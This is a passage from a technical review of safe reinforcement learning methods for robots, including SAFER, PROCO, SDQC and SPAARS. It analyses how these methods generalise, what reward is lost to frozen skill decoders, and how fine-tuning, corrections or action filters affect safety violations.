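SAFER's experiments hardly test any of these gaps. Slack and colleagues describe SAFER as generalising to new tasks, but they chose the six evaluation tasks from the 40 that supplied the recordings, and nothing in their account suggests that they held those six out of the training data. Only the high-level policy had to learn each task from scratch.

The tasks are also very similar. The object and the container's height and width change, but the robot arm, the fixed camera, the reward and the safety rule stay the same. Success on a seventh task of this kind would show that the skills work with an unfamiliar container size, but it would not show that they work with a different kind of danger.

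The weakest results, success rates of 21.0% on Task 1 and 28.1% on Task 4, therefore came on tasks that the recordings included. If the 1,000,000 recorded steps were divided evenly, each task supplied about 25,000. The recordings for some tasks may have contained few successful attempts, especially if the container was narrow and the scripted policy noisy. The short training or the latent bound could also explain the low success rates. Slack and colleagues do not report the number of successful recordings for each task, which would help to separate these explanations.

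On Task 1, SAFER still committed about a tenth as many violations as PARROT, which never succeeded. We would expect this if the recorded data contained little useful behaviour but covered the hazard well. Task 4 supports this explanation less, because the difference in violations was well within the variation between runs.

Slack and colleagues expect the latent bound to carry over if the recordings are diverse enough to cover most situations the agent meets. But covering most situations may not be enough. For example, if the recordings cover 95% of situations, and 1% of actions are unsafe in those situations and 50% in the rest, then about 3.5% of all actions are unsafe, and almost three quarters of these occur in the uncovered 5% of situations. A high-level policy could also increase this share by seeking out uncovered situations that offer more reward.

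### New goals between the old ones

Lin and Brown test new goals more directly in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*. In five of their six environments, the preference data did not include some of the downstream goals. The missing goals were locations away from the four corners in Reach, speeds between the users' two preferred speeds in Run and Circle, and 36 of the 40 directions in Ant and Swimmer.

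All the new goals lie between old ones. Lin and Brown chose the corners in Reach because an agent can get to any point in the square by combining movements towards them. This would not work for a target outside the square, and speeds of 0 and 5 similarly give little help with a speed of 8. They also chose moderately difficult tasks, on which all methods could perform well, to make differences in safety easier to see. This is reasonable for measuring safety, but it leaves out tasks that need behaviour missing from the recorded experience.

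Even the new directions may not have required new behaviour. In Ant and Swimmer, the reward is the robot's speed in the target direction. An agent that always moved at the speed limit in the nearest of the four known directions would earn a fraction of the ideal reward equal to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the target. That fraction is 71% in the worst case, at 45 degrees, and 90% on average over the 40 directions.

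Safe-VPL's normalised reward was 0.90 on Ant and 0.88 on Swimmer. The match may be a coincidence, because the reference score comes from a trained agent that may not be optimal. These averages do not show that the agent combined skills to move in new directions. Safe-CPL's 0.99 on Swimmer is better evidence, but another method scored 1.34 there, so the reference was not hard to match. Separate results for each direction would be more informative.

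The safety rules did not change between the preference data and the downstream tasks. Reach comes closest to testing unfamiliar states, because its hazards are in different places in each episode. Both skill methods had their highest normalised cost on Reach, although the type of hazard was familiar.

### More users, slightly worse results

To test whether more users would improve coverage, Lin and Brown varied the number of simulated users, spacing their preferred speeds or directions evenly over a fixed range. As the number rose, performance fell modestly, while safety stayed much better than with the task reward alone. They show these results only in charts.

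Each extra user filled a gap between existing goals, so the test measured denser coverage of the same range rather than wider coverage. The slight decline suggests that denser coverage also has drawbacks. The encoder has to distinguish more kinds of user with the same four-component z, and Lin and Brown suggest that a large number of distinct goals could exceed the model's capacity or cause several goals to collapse into one. They also note that the number of distinct goals should matter rather than the number of users, since a thousand users who share two goals teach the model only two kinds of behaviour.

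Lin and Brown propose handling goals the skills can't reach by collecting preferences from more varied users and selecting the users whose goals match the downstream task. Selecting them would require some knowledge of the task in advance.

### Separating the goal from the danger

Most research on unfamiliar states concerns offline policies for a single task. Jiang, Jiang and Tan write in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that unrecorded states significantly harm these policies, and that steering the agent back towards recorded states is a popular remedy. This helps an agent that has strayed from the recorded states, but not one whose new task takes place in unfamiliar states.

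Some unfamiliar states are new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a driving task has 50 road layouts and 50 arrangements of obstacles, which makes 2,500 combinations. A set of 100 recordings can cover at most 4% of them, but it could still include every layout and every arrangement at least once.

In *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025) attribute unsafe behaviour at test time to such combinations. Their method, State Decoupling with Q-supervised Contrastive representation (SDQC), turns each observation into two representations, one for reward and one for cost, and the policy uses both to choose actions. In the example, the cost representation could represent an obstacle 10 m ahead as equally dangerous on every road.

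SDQC learns these representations using Q-values, which are estimates of future reward or cost. Earlier methods often needed a model of how the environment behaves to decide which states were equivalent. Yang and colleagues prove that SDQC's representation is coarser, meaning it treats more states as the same, and still preserves the optimal policy.

SDQC achieved almost zero violations on more than half of the tasks in the DSRL benchmark, while the best earlier method did so on only a quarter. Yang and colleagues also report that SDQC generalises better to unseen environments. Both results are for offline policies trained on a single task each, and there is no published test of SDQC with reusable skills.

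A skill learner could use the same idea by giving the decoder the cost representation and the high-level policy the reward representation. But this might not work when one feature affects both reward and cost. For example, a heavy load matters for a delivery and also lengthens the stopping distance.

A coarse representation could also make unmarked hazards worse. If all the recordings come from dry roads, wetness never affects the estimated cost, so the cost representation may leave it out. The agent would then treat a wet road as a dry one. The proof that the optimal policy is preserved would not cover dangers absent from the costs the method learned from.

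### Generating violations that nobody recorded

SAFER needs unsafe examples, and Slack and colleagues warn that it may not learn constraints that generalise if no violations exist and nobody can simulate them. Methods that learn from costs have a similar problem. If no recording contains a cost, LSPC's cost estimates V^c and Q^c both go to zero, so every action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the decoder imitates all the recordings equally.

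Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, study this situation. They are especially concerned with states that are safe now but make a violation unavoidable. For example, a supervisor might stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The recording then contains no collision, even though the robot could no longer have avoided one by itself. Their method, PROCO, has five steps:

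1. A language model reads a description of the state variables and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
2. The researchers check the function on up to 100 real violations, all of which it should flag. It should also flag a share of the safe recordings that falls within a chosen range. If it fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.
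3. Several neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state.
4. Starting from recorded states, these networks simulate short trajectories with some random noise in the actions. PROCO keeps those that contain a violation.
5. A critic learns from the recorded and simulated data which states lead to unavoidable violations. An existing offline method then trains its policy on the recordings, using this critic to judge safety.

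The critic's target in the simulated data is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), max over s′ of V(s′)}

where h(s) is positive if the state is unsafe and zero or negative otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the safest action in the next state s′. The inner maximum takes the worst next state that any of the networks predicts. A positive Q is a warning that even the safest behaviour after this action may not avoid a violation.

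With the strict cost function, PROCO has to predict fewer steps ahead. In the earlier example, the car starts braking 24 m from a wall and crashes 20 steps later. If the cost function also marks the last 5 m before the wall as unsafe, the car reaches the unsafe area after 13 steps.

Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on Q that falls as prediction errors add up. Suppose h is 1 in unsafe states and −1 elsewhere, γ is 0.99, and each predicted step adds an error of 0.05. The bound is then about −0.18 after 20 steps and 0.18 after 13. Only the shorter prediction guarantees a warning, because its bound is above zero. However, the agent can then no longer use safe manoeuvres that end within 5 m of a wall.

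The PROCO experiments used 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks, with all unsafe data removed except 100 samples per task for checking the cost function. PROCO was added to three existing methods, LSPC, FISOR and CAPS. CAPS switches between policies to suit a cost limit. The table shows average normalised reward and cost. A task counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, a limit that probably means about ten violations per episode.

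| Method | Reward / cost without PROCO | Safe tasks | Reward / cost with PROCO | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| Plain imitation | 0.36 / 4.44 | 0 of 17 | not tested | not tested |

When the training data contained no violations, all three safety methods had a higher average cost than plain imitation. LSPC had stayed within its cost limits on all 28 tasks in its own evaluation, which used a different cost scale. PROCO made all three methods much safer on average, but their average reward fell by 50% to 72%.

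PROCO did not always improve safety. On Walker2d, adding it raised LSPC's cost from 0.00 to 2.08 and CAPS's from 0.39 to 2.83. LSPC also became less safe on Hopper. Xue and colleagues prove that PROCO won't make a policy less safe by underestimating the danger of recorded states, but this doesn't rule out other causes, such as a critic that rates so many actions as dangerous that its ratings don't distinguish the worst ones.

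The ablations show that the simulated violations matter, since safety fell significantly without the learned networks. Safety also fell when the cost function was no stricter than the rule or went unchecked. Longer simulations reduced safety on the navigation tasks, where the next state is harder to predict. Xue and colleagues also varied the amount of real unsafe data, and PROCO remained much safer than FISOR when such data were scarce. With all of it available, PROCO still improved safety but lost some reward.

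PROCO can therefore help with an unrecorded hazard, but only if someone describes it. If nobody mentions the vase, the language model has no instruction to penalise touching it. PROCO's cost function also depends on state variables with known meanings, whereas SAFER's robot sees only pixels. Xue and colleagues suggest using models that process images as a next step.

Like SDQC, PROCO trains an offline policy for a single task, so it is unclear how well it would work with reusable skills. Its simulated violations could serve as SAFER's unsafe examples, but a prediction error could mark a safe action as unsafe. SAFER's loss would also discourage the braking that comes just before a simulated crash, as in the earlier car example.

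### Varying task, state and hazard separately

Existing evaluations mostly change one thing or nothing:

| Evaluation | Task | States | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | included in the recordings | familiar boxes | same rule |
| Lin and Brown | new goals between old ones | new layouts in Reach | same rule |
| LSPC's driving test | same goal | new roads and traffic | same rule |
| Xue and colleagues | same task | same environment | violations removed, rule described in words |

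A better experiment could use SAFER's 40 grasping tasks, with 30 for training and 10 held out. The researchers would then make three changes to the held-out tasks:

- To change the task, they add a lip to the box so that the robot has to tilt the object.
- To change the state, they make the object heavier so that the arm overshoots at its usual speed. The recordings should include slower movements that remain safe.
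- To change the hazard, they put a glass beside the box and count contact with it as a violation.

Testing every combination of these changes, including no changes, would take eight conditions and show whether the effects add up or make each other worse. Varying the object's weight in steps would show how much it can differ from the recordings before the skills fail.

The comparison should include PARROT, SAFER and a version of SAFER trained on extra recordings of the changed conditions. The third is important because a task can be hard even when the data covers it well, as may be true of Tasks 1 and 4. If this version succeeds where ordinary SAFER fails, missing data probably caused the failure.

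The lip should mainly reduce success, and the heavier object should increase collisions with the box. SAFER should hit the glass about as often as PARROT, because neither has any information that it is dangerous. If SAFER hit the glass less often, that would suggest that its skills make it somewhat cautious around objects in general.

The experiment would need roughly 70 runs per condition, many more than is usual in this field, to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of violations. This estimate is based on the variation in SAFER's results on Task 4, where the standard deviation of violations was slightly larger than the mean.

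## What does the agent lose when the skills are frozen?

The high-level policy can only choose z, so with the decoder frozen, the agent can never do better than the best behaviour the decoder can already produce. Freezing does preserve whatever the skills learned from the safety labels, because training on the new task can't change them.

### The price of safety and lost skill

Let J(π) be the expected total reward, or return, of a policy π. Freezing the decoder then costs

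gap = J(best policy with raw actions) − J(best policy through the decoder)

A policy with raw actions can break the safety rule to earn more, so this gap includes reward that a safe agent should not earn. The best policy that always obeys the rule divides the gap into two parts:

gap = [J(best raw) − J(best safe)] + [J(best safe) − J(best through decoder)]

The left-hand bracket is the reward that every safe agent gives up to be safe. The right-hand bracket is lost skill, the reward that the agent could have earned safely if the decoder had allowed it.

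Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a 12 m corridor and loses 1 point for each second it takes. Its motors can reach 2 m/s, but the safety rule limits it to 1.2 m/s near people. The robots in the recorded data were cautious, so the decoder never outputs a speed above 1 m/s.

| Policy | Speed | Time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best with raw actions | 2.0 m/s | 6 s | −6 |
| Best that obeys the rule | 1.2 m/s | 10 s | −10 |
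| Best through the decoder | 1.0 m/s | 12 s | −12 |

The gap is 6 points, of which 4 come from obeying the safety rule and 2 from lost skill. If the decoder could reach 1.5 m/s, the return would be −8 and the gap only 2, but the robot would be breaking the rule. A small gap is therefore a good result only if violations are also low.

Frozen skills can limit the agent's performance for different reasons in different methods. SAFER's decoder is a flow, which gives every action its own z, so in principle it imposes no limit until the latent bound cuts off part of the space. A variational autoencoder usually can't rebuild every action exactly, so it limits performance even without a bound.

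### Estimating the two parts

Lin and Brown's results in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* allow a rough estimate of both parts. Their reference method had access to the true safety penalty, and its score of 1 can stand in for the best safe policy. The score of the agent trained on the task reward alone can stand in for the best raw policy. The offline results then give:

| Environment | Price of safety | Lost skill, Safe-VPL | Lost skill, Safe-CPL |
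|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Run | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Circle | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Ant | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Swimmer | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On average, the agent lost about six times as much reward to safety as to freezing the skills. The loss to safety was close to zero in Reach and Run, where, as Lin and Brown point out, the goals and the safety rule hardly conflict. In the three robot environments, the agent is rewarded for speed and the safety rule is a speed limit, so a safe agent has to give up reward.

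These estimates depend on how well each agent learned. On Swimmer, an agent trained with separate safety preferences scored 1.34 with almost no violations. If that is closer to the best safe score, the score given up for safety falls to 1.05 and Safe-VPL's lost skill rises to 0.46. On HalfCheetah, the task-only agent scored 2.80 instead of 1.85 when it could gather new experience, which more than doubles the estimated score given up for safety. The lost skill also includes any failure of the high-level policy to find the best z, so it doesn't measure the decoder alone.

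Frozen skills limit how well the agent can perform, but they help it learn faster. Lin and Brown compared agents over the first 500,000 steps of online training, and those with frozen skills needed far fewer steps to learn than an agent that had the true safety penalty but started from scratch.

### Penalising unlikely skills

A developer can move the ceiling without changing the decoder. Lin and Brown do this by adjusting β, the weight on their bonus for familiar skills. With a standard normal distribution over skills, the bonus amounts to a penalty of β‖z‖²/2.

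Lin and Brown tried β = 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 10. Smaller values earned more reward and raised the safety cost only mildly, leaving it far below that of the task-only agent. SAFER's latent bound involved a similar trade-off. Lin and Brown consider β easier to tune than ω, the weight in the sum of task reward and crowd reward, although they show the results for different β values only in charts.

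The limit of ±3 on each component of z may partly explain the low sensitivity to β. Suppose the estimated return rises by 1 for every unit of one component. The best choice is then z = 1/β, which is 0.1 for β = 10 and 1 for β = 1. For β = 0.1 it would be 10, but the limit cuts it to 3, as it does for the three smaller values of β. Four of the six settings would therefore give the same value. If this happened in the experiments, the low sensitivity depends on the skills near the limit being fairly safe, which may not hold for another set of skills.

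### How long should a skill last?

Skill length also affects what the agent can do. The ten-step skills that Zhang and Guo use reduce a 1,000-step task to 100 choices, but each skill runs without a new observation of the state and stops early only after a violation.

The earlier car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s and takes ten steps per second. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m ahead, partway through a ten-step skill that keeps the speed constant. The car can wait at most two steps, or 4 m, before braking, but it can't brake until the skill ends. If the obstacle is equally likely to appear after any of the ten steps, the car stops in time in only three cases out of ten. After the average wait of 4.5 steps, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

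Stopping a skill after a violation does not prevent that violation. The agent could instead run its risk search at every step and carry out only the first action of the chosen skill. This would raise the number of risk estimates per ten steps from 3,072 to 30,720, and the agent would again make 1,000 choices in a 1,000-step task.

Lin and Brown let the high-level policy switch skills at every step, which can exceed a total cost budget even if each skill alone stays within it. In their example, a task has two steps and a budget of 1. One skill incurs a cost of 1 only at the first step, and the other incurs a cost of 1 only at the second. An agent that uses the first skill and then switches to the other incurs a total cost of 2.

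Their remedy is to hold each skill for a fixed number of steps, T′. If T′ covers the whole episode, the agent stays within the budget but can't combine skills. They discuss this trade-off without testing it, but a simple calculation shows how slowly the protection improves. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, and no skill ever costs more than 10 in 100 steps, wherever it starts:

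| Steps between switches | Highest possible cost per episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 25 | 40 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 |

Holding skills for ten steps doesn't improve the worst case, because a skill could use up its whole budget in that time. The typical case might still improve, but only an experiment could show by how much.

Longer skills are easy to add when the agent gathers new experience. It stores the skill z it chose with the reward summed over T′ steps, and learns from these longer transitions. Adding them is harder with old recordings, because the z that would have produced each segment is unknown. Lin and Brown suggest training another encoder to infer z while keeping the skills fixed.

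### SPAARS: from latent exploration to raw actions

The most direct way to remove the ceiling is to stop using the decoder once it is no longer needed for exploration. *SPAARS* (Swaminathan and Hazra, 2026) explores in the latent space first, then switches to a policy that outputs raw actions. The paper calls the difference between the best raw policy and the best latent policy the exploitation gap.

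They bound the gap by

gap ≤ L·ε/(1 − γ)

where ε is the decoder's typical reconstruction error on the recordings and L is the largest change in the optimal future reward per unit change in the action. For example, if L = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 10. An agent that earns 1 point per step would have a discounted return of 100, so the ceiling could cost it up to a tenth of its return.

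The bound assumes that the recordings cover what the optimal policy does. Its proof averages the error over the states the optimal policy visits, but it should average over the states the latent policy visits. A latent policy that reaches unfamiliar states can therefore lose more than the bound allows. Swaminathan and Hazra also give a worst-case version that avoids this problem by using the largest reconstruction error anywhere.

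One reason for the agent to start in the latent space is that policy-gradient updates can be less noisy there. When z has k components and the action has d, the noise in a basic update falls to roughly k/d of its value in the action space, provided that returns vary no more among decoded actions than among raw ones. With two latent components and six motors, it would fall to about a third. This reduction doesn't apply to SAFER, whose flow has as many latent components as action components, or to LSPC, whose latent vector has 32 components.

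The version with a fixed schedule works as follows:

1. A conditional variational autoencoder trains on recorded pairs of states and actions, without rewards or safety labels. Its decoder then stays fixed.
2. A latent policy explores the task, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A separate raw policy learns to imitate the actions that the decoder produces.
3. This phase ends when the novelty bonus changes by less than 1% over a set period and the raw policy's imitation error is below a threshold.
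4. The agent then blends the two policies' actions, a = (1 − α)·a_latent + α·a_raw, while α rises from 0 to 1. The raw policy now learns from reward.
5. Once α reaches 1, the raw policy has full control and continues to train.

The second version replaces the final handover with a gate that chooses between the raw and latent policies for H steps at a time, or one step if the skills last only one step. Several critic networks estimate the future reward of the raw policy's action and the latent policy's decoded action. The gate picks the raw policy if its action has an average estimate more than a margin m higher and the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for that action is below σ_max. During a warm-up period, the latent policy always has control.

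The gate scores only the next action but commits the agent for all H steps. Swaminathan and Hazra also set m = 3 and σ_max = 10, but the highest possible return on their kitchen task is 4. If the critics' estimates are on the same scale, the critics would almost never disagree enough to trigger the safeguard that blocks the raw policy.

### What SPAARS gained

The main test used a simulated kitchen in which a robot has four subtasks, including opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The gated version used OPAL-style ten-step skills and started with a latent policy pre-trained on recordings from the same environment. The baseline was SUPE, an earlier method that explored with OPAL skills but had no pre-trained policy.

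| Test | Start | After 300,000 steps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, gated version | about 0.70 | 0.825 | SUPE: 0.75 |
| Hopper, scheduled version | about 55 | 92.7 ± 3.7 | offline method IQL: 66.3 |
| Walker, scheduled version | about 63 | 102.9 ± 9.4 | offline method IQL: 78.3 |

In the kitchen, SPAARS completed an average of 3.3 subtasks, against 3.0 for SUPE. It matched SUPE's final score in under 50,000 steps, while SUPE needed about 250,000. Swaminathan and Hazra credit this speed entirely to the pre-trained policy. They don't report a version that starts from the same policy and never leaves the latent space, so it is unclear how much the raw actions contributed to the final score.

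The Hopper and Walker results are averages over three runs. They don't show that SPAARS beats other methods that continue learning online, because IQL learned only from recordings while SPAARS had 300,000 steps of additional practice. On a maze task, the gated version did about as well as SUPE, with a score of around 0.9. The gate mostly chose the raw policy near the goal, where precise movements matter, and used the latent skills for the rest of the route. This supports the idea that the ceiling matters in only some states.

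### What protects the agent after the switch?

SPAARS stands for "Safer RL Policy Alignment through Abstract Exploration and Refined Exploitation of Action Space", but its paper reports only returns, not violations. A continuous decoder trained on two safe routes can also produce the dangerous actions between them, as in the earlier glass example. Safe recorded behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that every z decodes to a safe action, although Swaminathan and Hazra argue that it does.

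The paper's formal condition for safe recordings also depends on reward, since it requires the recorded policy's expected future reward to stay above a minimum. A reckless policy could meet this condition if the reward doesn't reflect the danger.

The handover adds its own risks. The raw policy starts by imitating the decoder, so its actions should be close to the decoder's at first. Swaminathan and Hazra show that the average distance between the blended and decoded actions is at most α·√ε_BC, where ε_BC is the imitation error. With ε_BC = 0.01 and α = 0.5, that is 0.05. But this bound covers the raw policy only before it starts learning from reward, and the average can be small even if the two actions differ greatly in a few dangerous states.

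In the glass example, suppose the agent has passed the pane equally often at −1 and +1. The raw policy minimises the squared distance to these actions, so it learns their average, 0, which is the centre of the pane. The imitation error in that state is 1, but if only 1% of states have such a choice and the policy imitates perfectly elsewhere, the average error across states is only 0.01. Blending can also break the glass. If the latent policy passes on the left and the raw policy on the right, α = 0.5 averages their actions and steers the agent into the pane. The gate avoids blending, but it could still choose a raw policy that has learned the average.

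Later, the raw policy optimises reward over all actions, with no safety labels in its objective. In the corridor example, it would speed up to 2 m/s and recover both the 2 points of lost skill and the 4 points given up for safety. The exploitation gap combines these two losses without separating them.

The gate could even favour the violation. If the whole trip is treated as one decision, driving at 1.2 m/s earns 2 points more than the decoder's best. That is below the margin of 3, so the gate keeps the latent policy. Driving at 2 m/s earns 6 points more, so the gate selects the raw policy.

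On Hopper, the return dipped during the handover before recovering. Walking robots often lose return by falling, although Swaminathan and Hazra don't report falls. Losing control during the handover would be a problem outside a simulator.

### Adding a correction to the decoded action

Instead of replacing the decoder, an agent can add a small learned correction to its output. PLAS, an offline method by Zhou, Bajracharya and Held that Swaminathan and Hazra compare with their own in theory, uses

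a = decoder(z, s) + ξ(s)

where ξ(s) is a bounded correction that depends on the state. The final action always stays within a fixed distance of a decoded one. Swaminathan and Hazra object that this leaves distant actions out of reach, but for safety that is an advantage.

How safe the agent remains depends on the size of the correction. In the corridor, a correction of up to 0.2 m/s raises the top speed to exactly 1.2 m/s, which recovers all the lost skill without breaking the rule. A correction of up to 0.5 m/s lets the robot reach 1.5 m/s, which breaks it. The developer can't tell from the new task's reward which correction is acceptable.

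In general, a correction of size r is harmless only if every action the decoder can produce is more than r away from the nearest unsafe action. Otherwise, the high-level policy can choose a z that decodes to an action within r of an unsafe one, and the correction can then make that action unsafe.

Small corrections can also add up. If each action moves a gripper and every correction adds 0.2 cm in the same direction, the gripper is 2 cm off course after a ten-step skill. A decoder that reads the state at each step may steer it back, but a SPiRL-style decoder can't.

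### Fine-tuning the decoder

Fine-tuning keeps training the decoder on the new task, so the skills can improve. OPAL does this when it learns a task from recordings. But if the decoder was trained with safety labels, the new reward can gradually undo what it learned from them. In the earlier gripper example, if dropping the hot pot saves time on the new task, fine-tuning on the reward makes dropping it likely again.

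A common precaution is to penalise the fine-tuned decoder for moving away from the original, for example with a KL term. This gives weak protection against rare unsafe actions, because a small average change in behaviour can still include a large relative increase in their probability. Suppose the original decoder takes an unsafe action with a probability of 0.1% per step, and the KL divergence from it may not exceed 0.1. The probability of the unsafe action can still rise to about 3.7%. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one violation then rises from about 10% to about 98%.

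The agent could also keep training on the labelled recordings while it learns the new task. Each update would combine the new reward with a loss like SAFER's or PreSa's. The two terms would be hard to balance, for the same reason that ω was hard to choose. SAFER's tiny weight on unsafe actions would probably have little effect against a strong task reward.

### Filtering raw actions

The developer can also protect a raw policy, a corrected skill or a fine-tuned decoder by filtering its output. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection* analyses filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The developer can either treat such a filter as part of the environment, so that the policy learns from the results of the filtered actions, or build it into the policy as a differentiable layer.

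In the corridor, a filter that caps the speed at 1.2 m/s would give the ideal result, a return of −10 with no violations. But the filter can slow learning, because requests for 1.5 m/s and 2 m/s produce the same movement and the same reward, so the policy can't learn from them that 2 m/s is further over the limit.

This filter is easy to write because the rule is a number. If the rule exists only as labelled examples, a model has to learn the filter from them. The model could reject every action that is unlikely in the recordings, but that would bring back the decoder's 1 m/s ceiling. A classifier trained on the safety labels could allow more. Suppose the recordings contain safe runs at up to 1 m/s and violations from 1.5 m/s upwards. The labels fit any speed limit between these two values, so the classifier might allow 1.2 m/s, which is safe, but it might also allow 1.4 m/s, which is not.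 To recover the lost skill with confidence, someone would have to record and label runs at speeds in between.
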